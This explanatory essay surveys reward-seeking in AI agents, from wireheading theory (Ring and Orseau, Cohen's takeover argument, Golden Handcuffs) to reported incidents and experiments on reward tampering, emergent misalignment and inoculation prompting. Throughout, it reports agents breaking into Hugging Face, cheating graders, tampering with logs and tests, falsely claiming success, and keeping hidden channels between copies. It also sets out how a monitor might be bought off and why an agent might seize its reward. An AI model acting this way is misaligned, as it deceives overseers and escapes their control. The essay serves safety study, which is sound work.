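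A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in an evaluation of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title adds that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours. They then worked together for several days to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

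This behaviour fits reward-seeking well. The agents already had a way to cheat but kept working because the scorer might reject it, so they cared about its verdict. They also changed their approach over several days, which a simple habit would not explain. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, so they are unlikely to have misread the task. It remains unclear whether they wanted the scorer's approval for its own sake or for some other purpose. About 1,200 agents were also exchanging messages, so some may have been following others.

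Khursheed and colleagues mention another incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets on the grounds that they were simulated. Their own experiments show how training can produce such arguments, so the model may not have simply misread its situation. They trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of rules, then rewarded it for breaking one of them by answering harmful requests that looked like maths problems. By the end, the model argued in its reasoning that its rules did not apply before giving 92 per cent of its harmful answers. It once described a makeshift knife as "just a small weapon". A version that had never learned the rules argued this way before only 34 per cent of its harmful answers.

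The model that knew the rules seems to have learned to explain them away because this let it earn reward without openly breaking them. A convenient mistake in a model's reasoning may therefore be a product of the reward rather than the original cause of the behaviour, and correcting it may not help much. When Khursheed and colleagues reminded the models of their rules, the rate of harmful answers stayed well above its level before the training.

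They found something similar with coding tasks. One of the rules was never to game an evaluation, but models that had learned it still learned to cheat when training rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models that had learned the rules. Yet on short writing tasks, which were very unlike the coding tasks in training, these models still cheated less than the original. The study did not change the models' beliefs about grading, so it doesn't show whether they had become reward-seekers or had learned to cheat on a certain kind of task.

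### Graded tasks and everyday work

Many people use these models every day without seeing anything like the Hugging Face incident. In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that a good theory must also explain this. He uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost daily for programming and software design discussions, and says he has not seen it cheat. A model that always looked for a grader to satisfy would waste much of its effort, because design discussions usually have no hidden score.

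He distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from the flexible pursuit of reward by whether the behaviour adapts to new evidence. His main example of a reflex is the distinctive style of Claude Fable 5, which he suspects comes from automated judges that simple verbal tricks can satisfy. If a user says the style is annoying, the model will agree and even explain why, but it keeps writing the same way. If it were pursuing the user's approval, it would change its style. He thinks most of the bad behaviour people meet in everyday use is reflexive, while flexible pursuit of reward appears in tasks that look as if they will be graded.

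This is compatible with the contrastive belief experiments, which measured behaviour on tasks with many signs of grading. But one of the researchers behind them objected in the comments that the writer gave too much weight to his own experience, since other users regularly see models game ordinary coding tasks. The writer replied that he already accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and that his claim was about where they do so.

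Another commenter suggested that good behaviour in everyday use might also come from reinforcement learning. Developers may train models on realistic requests with graders that apply many criteria at once. If a model can't guess what such a grader will check, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. A reward-seeker would then look helpful in everyday use because it was trying to score well.

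The difference might also come more from supervision than from grading. Another comment points out that graded tasks are often long and unsupervised, while most everyday work involves frequent corrections from a person. This commenter had left coding agents to work for hours until several hundred tests passed. The agents reported success, but they had disabled 15 of the tests as impossible and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. Because tests are also a sign of grading, this example doesn't separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by giving a model equally long, unsupervised work with and without signs of a grader.

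## The argument that a capable reward-seeker would take control of its reward

The coding agents that disabled tests and the agents that broke into Hugging Face interfered with a grader to get a passing result. A more capable reward-seeker might take full control of the grader, set its own reward to the maximum and stop people from changing it back. Theorists made this argument years before language models began interfering with graders. It is the strongest case against building reward-seekers because it applies even if the designers choose a perfect reward.

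### An agent that can rewrite what it sees

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs whatever program the agent gives it. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show something else. The box stands for any shortcut a real agent might use to tamper with its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

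Their agents are versions of AIXI, an idealised learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for working out what a goal would lead to in an agent with no other limits. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ in what they value:

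- The reinforcement-learning agent values reward, which reaches it as part of what it observes. It programs the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent values reaching a goal quickly, but it judges success by its observations. It programs the box to show the observations that count as success.
- The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions. It programs the box to show something predictable.
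- The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has written itself teach it nothing about the world outside.

The reinforcement-learning agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box earns at least P on average, and leaving it alone earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

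P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work turns to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure, and one that expects 0.9 by the time it is 91 per cent sure. The goal-seeking agent may need to be far less sure, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If the real work takes ten steps and a fake takes three, a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists is enough.

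Replacing reward with a goal does not solve the problem if the agent uses its own inputs to judge whether the goal has been met. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's values over its model of the world instead, which requires an accurate model.

The reinforcement-learning agent also has an advantage over the other two agents that use the box. They have to replace what they see with invented observations, while it only has to overwrite one number, its reward, so it can keep watching the world. It also has a reason to watch. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. An agent with its code intact always gets a reward of 1 from the box, so it receives full reward for exactly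 as long as its code stays unmodified. The best policy for getting reward is therefore the same as the best policy for an agent that only wants to survive.

Ring and Orseau proved this for the simple case and for an agent that already knows its environment. They call most of their results "statements" and "arguments" because many are not theorems. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

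### The camera and the box

Ring and Orseau gave their agent a delusion box and assumed it had explored enough to know about the box. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (AI Magazine, 2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to explain why an agent would look for one. Cohen defended the paper in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

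Their example starts with a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the designers don't need a proxy. They point a camera at the screen, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can write down a complete model of the real world, so the agent must learn how its actions affect that number.

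Two hypotheses explain the agent's experience equally well. In the first, which Cohen calls the distal model, reward is the number the box displays. In the second, the proximal model, reward is the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been the same, so past data favours neither hypothesis. But the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent gets 1, so it drops the distal model and no longer has any reason to care what the box displays.

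The designers could try to teach the agent that rewards from paper do not count. In the interview, one of the hosts suggested doing this by covering the camera a few times during training. Cohen replied that the designers would need some signal, such as a button, to mark those rewards as false. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model that also fits all the data, in which reward is the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen would like someone to find out whether enough such complications would make the proximal model too unwieldy for the agent to consider.

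The paper's conclusion rests on six assumptions, which Cohen lists in his essay:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how an unknown environment works.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on them.
3. It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one.
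4. An experiment to separate the two models is possible and cheap.
5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules some achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a wide enough range of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less than perfect opponent at a game, if winning is possible.

The first four lead the agent to test the models and settle on the proximal one. A rough calculation shows why it would run the test. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work, gives the proximal model only a 1 per cent chance of being true, and earns nothing during the one step the test takes. If the proximal model is true, the agent can earn 1 on every later step, which is 0.4 more than it earns by honest work. With 1,000 steps ahead of it, the agent gives up 0.6 to run the test and can expect to gain about 0.01 × 0.4 × 999 ≈ 4.

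### From controlling the reward to defending it

A piece of paper in front of a camera is harmless in itself, but the agent's efforts to protect it could be dangerous. The agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible, and it can never be certain of succeeding. In a Startup Daily article, the researchers list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that could damage the camera, and point out that more energy can always reduce the risk. People need some of that energy to grow food, and they would want to switch the agent off once they saw what it was doing. Assumption 5 implies that the agent could probably take control of the resources it needs, and assumption 6 implies that it would win the contest with people. The version of the article in The Decoder concludes that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

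One of the interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't simply hack its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that the agent would still need to secure the computer, because setting a memory cell to its maximum value today achieves little if engineers shut the computer down tomorrow. The agent would also have to avoid any visible tampering until people could no longer stop it.

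He thinks an off switch would not help much. Even an agent that ignored the switch might set up a second program to protect its reward, because a good plan would still work if the agent were unplugged. Switching off the agent would then leave the second program running. He is equally doubtful about using other advanced agents as guards. If they also want reward, the most capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to object.

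The conclusion applies only to agents that plan far ahead, have to learn how their environment works, and are capable enough to take over the world. Cohen doesn't claim that a human-level agent would be dangerous in this way. Assumption 5 is the boldest, because people's failure to rule something out is usually weak evidence that it can be done. Cohen still considers the assumption very likely to hold. He gave each way the argument could fail a probability that he thought generous, added them up, and got at most a 61 per cent chance of survival. These numbers are one researcher's judgement. Most of the disagreement is about whether real agents would meet the earlier assumptions.

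### Agents that do not plan for reward

Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target bears on the first and third assumptions. If training produces an agent that wants to put rubbish in bins, the agent does not need a theory of where its reward comes from. Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend its first few attempts at each game working out what raises the score, and then do that. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward. He argues that an agent that does well across many environments must be capable of this and would find the same strategy useful elsewhere.

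He accepts that some agents would be an exception. For a chess program that has only ever seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. The program would never test the second theory, so assumption 3 fails. He sees no real difference here between saying that the agent believes reward comes from winning, as he does, and saying that it just wants to win, as Turner does. But an agent that does useful work in the world has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. This applies to language models, which have read about graders before their reinforcement learning begins.

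The video-game example shows that a capable agent must use the score as evidence about what to do, but not that it would fake the score. De Font-Reaulx distinguishes between reward as a signal and reward as a target. An agent that treats the score as a signal of what its designers want would learn nothing from a number it had written itself, just as a doctor would learn nothing about a fever by holding the thermometer over a candle. Cohen's agent behaves differently because it is built to pursue whatever best predicts the rewards it observes. The argument therefore applies to reward-seekers, and a designer who builds one on purpose can't answer it by citing Turner. For other agents, it remains an open question whether training turns them into reward-seekers.

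Turner also points out that people learn from the brain's reward signals and mostly do not devote their lives to seeking them. Cohen replies that people are not purely products of reinforcement learning. They also want things because of innate drives, such as sexual attraction, which they feel before any experience could have rewarded it. That is a good answer about people, but it weakens his case about language models, which aren't purely products of reinforcement learning either. They have already learned from text to imitate people with many different aims.

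Deployed models complicate the argument further because they typically receive no reward. Cohen considers an agent that knows it will never see another reward and aims for the reward it would have received. It cannot test the two hypotheses, because they no longer predict different observations. If it still gives some weight to both, it is rational for it to act on both. In the magic box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting it and to improving the world. Cohen regards such designs as potentially safe, and certainly better than an agent that cares only about the camera.

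### Short episodes and bounded rewards

An agent that cares only about the near future has much less to gain from experiments. In the earlier calculation, cutting the agent's horizon from 1,000 steps to 5 reduces the expected value of the test from about 4 to 0.016, while the loss from running it stays at 0.6. Cohen agrees that assumption 4 fails if the horizon is short enough.

He also helped to design an agent that relies on this. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) starts from the danger that a reinforcement learner will seek power to intervene in its own reward. The paper's agent, which Cohen's essay describes as Boxed Myopic AI, works inside a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximize only the reward in the current episode. Tripwires end the episode if anything threatens the seal, so anything the agent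 might gain in the outside world would come too late to affect that reward.

Cohen doubts that many developers would choose this arrangement unless a law required it, because it is inconvenient and many companies want agents that pursue long-term goals. A short horizon also leaves an agent with a motive for small-scale tampering, such as editing its tests to pass them within the same episode. The agent itself must also care only about the short term, and training may produce one that plans further ahead than its developers intended.

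Capping reward is less effective, because reward is already capped at 1 in the magic box example. An agent that maximises expected reward still prefers a 99.99999 per cent chance of keeping that maximum to a 99.9999 per cent chance. This remains true if it bases its choices on average reward. Capping legitimate rewards at 0.9 and having a monitor look for plans expected to earn more would not help much either. Cohen expects an agent trying to avoid the monitor to settle for the highest reward that does not set it off.

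The ceiling does limit how much the agent can gain. Raising the probability from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent adds 0.0000009 per step, or less than one step's full reward over a million steps. A gain that small would justify building a comet shield only if it carried almost no risk, and would not justify a fight that the agent might lose.

### When people pay in full

The risk of losing matters most if people are already giving the agent nearly everything it could want. Suppose honest work brings an average reward of h per step, allowing for the chance that people one day stop paying. An attempt at seizure succeeds with probability q and brings 1 per step from then on, while failure gets the agent shut down with nothing. Seizure is worth trying only if

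q > h

An agent that earns 0.6 without taking control of its reward should try to take control if it has a 61 per cent chance of success, while one that earns 0.99 should wait until it is more than 99 per cent sure. Satiation, which means granting the agent the reward it wants whatever it does, works by raising the amount it earns without taking control.

This helps most with moderately capable agents. For an agent that can almost certainly beat us, q is close to 1, and h has to account for bankruptcies, wars, changes of policy and new engineers. People would have to be more reliable than the defences the agent could build for itself. Cohen's sixth assumption is meant to cover this case, and if it holds, generosity only delays the agent's attempt to take control.

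Cohen made a remark in the interview that supports the other side. Asked why the agent would not take its own computer apart to get even closer to its reward, he said that once things are going extremely well, actions that nobody has ever tried become less attractive, because something could go wrong. Taking over the world is also untried, so an agent that already gets high reward and is wary of untried actions might not attempt it. Cohen has since based a design on this idea.

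### A ban on long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in 2024, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that safety tests are unlikely to reveal the problem, because an agent that can plan far ahead may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. They proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build one.

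No major government has adopted such a ban. In an earlier essay, Cohen thought a workable law was possible, and had drafted one, but he gave at most a 30 per cent chance that every wealthy and livable jurisdiction would pass something like it, and 20 per cent that governments would enforce it successfully. The proposal also depends on regulators recognising a dangerous planner before anyone finishes building it.

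### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) offers a technical answer, an agent that still maximises reward but is wary of anything new. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks a reward could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it expects more of the same, so it has little to gain from trying a new scheme and a lot to lose.

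The design includes one or more mentors, which are human operators or AI policies that the designers trust. At each step the agent calculates the value it expects from acting on its own judgement. If this falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the action. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent sees a probability p that something in its situation will bring a reward of −1,000 from now on. Its expected value is then at most

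1 − 1,001p

which reaches −1 when p is about 0.2 per cent. With L at a million, two chances in a million are enough. A mentor does not need to recognise every possible catastrophe. It only needs to know something safe to do.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, with a probability of 1/t^(1/3) at step t. Their turns get longer over time. The mentors' share of the time in control eventually shrinks towards zero, but can do so slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in the paper implies that mentors still choose about 70 per cent of the actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth.

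The main safety result concerns any event E that a computer program can recognise from the record of what has happened. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own reward-maximising policy will never be the first to bring E about. A mentor has to do it first. The proof uses the agent's open-mindedness. Like AIXI, it gives some weight to every computable theory that fits its experience, and one such theory is that reward will drop to −L for ever as soon as E happens. If E has never happened, nothing in the agent's experience contradicts this. The simpler E is, the shorter the theory and the more weight it gets. When L is large enough, that weight is sufficient to hand control to a mentor.

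This makes the second assumption of the argument about the camera fail. If the event "a piece of paper covers the camera" is simple enough to describe, and no mentor has ever covered the camera, the agent will not run the test, however informative it would be.

The second result is that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost every step, if real rewards are never negative and the agent gives some weight to the true theory of its environment. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows only a little faster than T^(2/3).

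The safety result requires a large L, but a large L weakens the capability result. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the L that the safety result requires. A description of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen letters of ordinary text, requires an L of at least 10³⁰ if C is not negative. But the capability bound contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), and until that term falls below T, the bound allows the agent to do as badly as possible on every step. Even if L is only 1,000, the term stays above T for about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. A real agent might learn far sooner than the bound guarantees, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will be needed to find out whether some value of L gives enough safety and enough capability.

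They acknowledge other limits. The agent as defined is not computable, so any working version would be an approximation, and the proofs would not automatically apply to it. The agent cannot distinguish welcome novelty from dangerous novelty, so it may be unable to cure a disease if the cure requires something no mentor could achieve. The guarantee does not cover a catastrophe that a mentor causes. The agent might also create a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

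### Reward tampering in language models

Until 2024 the argument rested almost entirely on theory. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to produce reward tampering in a language model. They trained the model on a series of tasks with faulty rewards that encouraged increasingly blatant misbehavior. Early tasks rewarded it for flattering a user's political views, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it had access to the code that calculated its reward.

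The model rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14 per cent). In 7 of the 45 it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering and cheating on the early tasks made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The experiment showed that a model trained on minor gaming could go on to alter its own reward without having practised doing so. It did not show that ordinary training would lead a model to do this, because the researchers had chosen tasks that rewarded dishonesty, and even then tampering was very rare.

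Later models have tampered much more readily. Redwood Research's two coding models learned to edit test files, which is a simple form of tampering, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face went further.

These cases only partly fit Cohen's account. When an interviewer suggested that less advanced agents might cause similar but smaller disasters, Cohen doubted it, because an agent that acts suspiciously before it can take over gets shut down and loses long-term reward. The Hugging Face agents attacked even though they could not have taken over. Agents that cared about reward over many years would have had good reason to avoid suspicion. The attack makes more sense if they cared about the result of that one evaluation, or if they planned badly. In either case, an agent can do serious damage for the sake of its score long before it is capable enough for Cohen's argument to apply.

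## Harms that need no seizure of the reward

A reward-seeker can do serious harm without taking control of its reward. It may do poor work that passes every check, or help an outsider who offers it reward. Its aims may change while people are using it. The training that taught it to game graders may also make it behave badly when nobody is grading it. Only this last worry has direct experimental support. There is some evidence from everyday use that agents oversell poor work, but the claim that this could end in disaster is a forecast, as are the worries about outsiders and changing aims. These forecasts come mainly from Alex Mallen, who calls his analysis speculative.

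### Work that only looks good

Suppose a company asks an agent whether a new model is safe to release. Reviewers can rerun the agent's tests and check its statistics, but they can't easily tell whether it has thought of the dangers that matter most. An agent that wants a good review will take care over the tests and statistics, but it has little reason to look for a danger if nobody would notice that the report left it out. In his essay for Redwood Research, Mallen calls the result Potemkin work, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

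Mallen expects safety research to suffer more than capabilities research. A capabilities team can run an experiment and see whether test scores rise, but a mistaken safety argument may look fine until something goes wrong. As companies hand more of their research to AI, capabilities could therefore advance faster than safety without anyone noticing. How bad this would be depends on the company's plans. If it relies on AI to solve the safety problems, he thinks sloppy work would probably be catastrophic. If it relies on people to solve them while AI development slows, sloppy agents might even help by giving them more time, because the skills needed for good safety research may be the same ones that would speed up AI progress.

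Agents already make their work look better than it is. Joseph Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study by the research organisation Transluce of real coding sessions, in which agents often claimed success they had not achieved or weakened the processes meant to check them. Nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Telling an agent that the work matters may not help much. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero also cites, the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original prompt. It was still 70 per cent when the prompt said researchers would use the result to fight Alzheimer's disease, and 95 per cent when it asked the agent to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

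None of this shows that the agents wanted reward. Mallen points out that an agent may do poor work on hard-to-check tasks because training gave it little useful feedback on them, or because training penalised long answers and so discouraged thoroughness. An agent that lacks the skill will do badly whether or not it expects a check, whereas a reward-seeker will try to guess how someone might check its work and do better on the parts it expects them to look at.

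That responsiveness also supports the best reply. To redirect a reward-seeker, developers mainly have to change its beliefs about what earns reward, and it can then work out what to do. Mallen therefore expects a small amount of training with high-quality grading to improve its work quickly. If the agent trusts its developers, describing the new grading in the prompt may be enough. The late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that beliefs about grading can change behavior in this way.

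Mallen proposes that developers reserve a part of the prompt in which they never lie about rewards. If developers describe generous grading they don't intend to carry out, he expects agents that share notes or learn during deployment to find out and stop believing them.

Better grading still requires someone who can recognise good work. Unannounced spot checks help with faults that a reviewer would find if she looked, because the agent can't tell which parts she will examine, but they don't help with faults that no reviewer would recognise. For those, developers might have to wait to see how the work turns out, and an agent that cares only about the current episode won't care about a result next year. Mallen suggests a chain of forecasts, in which developers reward the agent according to next month's forecast of the outcome, reward next month's forecaster according to the forecast of the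 month after, and so on until they know the real outcome. He would use such rewards sparingly, partly because an agent that learns to care about distant rewards may also respond to those that someone else controls.

### Reward from someone other than the developers

An agent that wants reward may not care who provides it. Reward is only a number attached to an action, so anyone who gains control of the right computers can grant it at almost no cost. Mallen describes three ways in which a person or an AI seeking power could use this to influence an agent:

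- **A promise:** The adversary contacts the agent and offers reward later for help now. A single ambitious copy of a model could recruit other copies in this way, through a shared memory or hidden messages, even if each of them cares only about its own reward.
- **Reward after the fact:** The adversary never contacts the agent. The agent reasons that whoever ends up in power may look back through the records and reward the actions that helped.
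- **Simulation:** Whoever ends up in power could run many simulations of the agent's present situation and reward the simulated agents that help. If there were 999 simulations for every real case and the agent could not tell them apart, it might conclude that it was almost certainly in a simulation. Mallen calls this anthropic capture, where "anthropic" refers to reasoning about which observer one is and not to the company.

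The danger is clearest in an agent that developers use as a monitor. A reward-seeking monitor is normally useful, because it earns reward by reporting another agent's misbehaviour and gains nothing by covering it up. But suppose it detects an attempt to seize power. Reporting the attempt earns a reward of 1, and the monitor believes the attackers would give it 1,000 for its silence if they won. It will then keep quiet if it thinks they have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. A monitor that places no value on reward beyond 1 will report them, because reporting already earns 1 and silence can be worth that much only if the attackers win.

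How far ahead the agent looks also matters. An agent that wants reward before the end of the day will ignore a reward that might arrive in ten years, but one that wants its present action to receive a high score, whenever somebody assigns it, may take that reward into account. Mallen considers influence without any contact plausible but quite uncertain, because the agent would have to expect someone other than its developers to control these rewards, and because rivals might offer rewards for opposite actions. He lists an open question for experiments: whether models trained to seek reward think about who will be able to reward them.

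The remedy Mallen favours most is for developers to make their continued control look likely and attractive to the agent. They would do this mainly through conditional satiation, which means giving the agent most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. The agent then has a reason to support its developers, and an adversary has less to offer it. Developers could also make the agent believe that adversaries are likely to fail, but an agent with false beliefs about power would give bad strategic advice, so he would consider this mainly for monitors.

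Another proposal is to train an agent to respond only to its developers' incentives. Different people would design different rewards for copies of the agent in situations that look identical, and the developers would deploy only the copy trained on their own reward. They could also search the agent's written reasoning or internal activity for thoughts about outside rewards, and either block the resulting actions or train against such thoughts. Training against them is risky because, as Rogero notes, models penalised for suspicious reasoning can learn to hide it and continue to cheat.

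### When there is no reward to seek

Most deployed models receive no reward, which leaves a reward-seeker without a clear aim. It may act as though it were still in training, or fall back on other motives such as wanting to help. Mallen worries that a capable agent might instead reflect on what it wants and settle on something more ambitious. It could also develop a more ambitious aim by chance, or because someone gives it a very ambitious task. An agent that has covered up one mistake may also need to hide the cover-up, which gives it more and more to lose if people find out.

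Such a change could matter even if it were rare. If each of a million sessions has a one in a million chance of producing an agent with a dangerous long-term aim, the chance that at least one will do so is 63 per cent. That agent would benefit from persuading other copies to share its aim, through memory files, messages or the code they all work on. An agent that wants only a high score on its current task has no comparable reason to spread its aim or protect it from change. Mallen therefore expects long-term aims to prevail over score-seeking when the two compete.

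His example of a trait spreading is a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Adopting a strange name is far from having a durable plan, but some agents have also kept a channel open between copies. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models passed messages through an internal software management system for over two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and later gained administrator control of the system. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. The company removed the agents' access and fixed the flaws, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system. The agents were apparently trying to cheat on their tests, so this is evidence about how an aim could spread, not about whether reward-seeking gives way to other aims.

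The best evidence on how a reward-seeker behaves without a grader is more reassuring. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained an Anthropic model, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 production environments with graders they knew it could fool. It became willing to do great harm for a high score. But where it had no clear grader and no harmful way to earn reward, it appeared aligned, and they found no sign that it wanted to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond the current episode. However, these were evaluations, and an agent that runs for months and shares a memory with thousands of others has more opportunities to change.

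Mallen's reply relies on the agents not starting with a common plan. Developers can restrict messages that people cannot read, use monitors with no memory of earlier sessions, and keep auditing agents throughout deployment. They can also test how well their safeguards stop an aim from spreading. In the usual test, a red team controls all of the agent's actions. Mallen would let the team control only a small share of them and see whether the team could cause harm elsewhere.

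Continuing to train agents while people use them might also help, because it would give them a reward to seek and leave less room for other aims. But training against the misbehaviour people notice may only teach agents to avoid being caught. If the reward depends on the success of the whole deployment, agents may also come to treat the deployment as one long episode and help one another deceive the developers.

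### How learning to cheat can spread

Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, models trained to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to game graders could have a similar effect.

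*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design, which the researchers repeated at the UK AI Security Institute. They first taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through either hints in its prompt or synthetic document finetuning. They then applied reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat ended the program with a success signal before the tests ran. Another returned an object that counted as equal to anything the tests compared it with. A third used a configuration file that the testing software reads.

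After this training, the Anthropic team gave the models six evaluations and averaged the rates of misaligned behaviour. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if it catches one more human manager breaking the rules. The model can frame a colleague by inventing a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop the company installing a system that would detect misaligned AI.

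Learning to cheat greatly increased several kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, attempts to disrupt monitors and sabotage of safety research. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that further safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment from evaluations that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70 per cent of the effect remained on some tests where the model had to act as an agent. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have missed the remaining misalignment.

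The effect is less consistent in other models. Golechha and colleagues trained two sizes of Olmo 3, a fully open model, and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss. With hints in the prompt, all four learned to cheat, but the effect on misalignment varied. In the worst run that relied on documents alone, a small Olmo model framed its colleague 65 per cent of the time, although its average across the tests was 12.8 per cent. In a second run with the same set-up, the model framed its colleague 39 per cent of the time. The larger gpt-oss model's misalignment barely changed when the prompt contained hints, and it fell when the researchers accidentally combined the hints with the documents.

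*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The study used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and the model had to cheat to pass. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Both replications were small compared with the training of a commercial model, and neither can explain why some models are more vulnerable than others.

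### Giving a model permission to cheat

The most promising reply is inoculation prompting, in which developers permit a model to game the reward during training and withdraw that permission at deployment. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. In Anthropic's study, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and the company has begun to use it when training Claude.

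Encouraging a behaviour during training can make a model less likely to show it later. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English if the instruction was absent, but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

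The logit from the two-action policy shows how this could work. Suppose a model cheats 1 per cent of the time, which is a logit of −4.6, and training continues until it cheats 99 per cent of the time, a logit of 4.6. Training has to raise the logit by 9.2. Now suppose that a prompt permitting cheating makes the untrained model cheat 90 per cent of the time, a logit of 2.2. Training then has to add only 2.4. If the effects of the prompt and the training simply add together, removing the prompt leaves a logit of

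−4.6 + 2.4 = −2.2

The model now cheats about 10 per cent of the time, instead of the 99 per cent it would have without the inoculation prompt. The same reasoning applies to a general willingness to do wrong. Rewarding cheating when the rules forbid it strengthens whatever makes the model willing to break them, but when the rules permit it, an obedient model can cheat too, so training has less to change.

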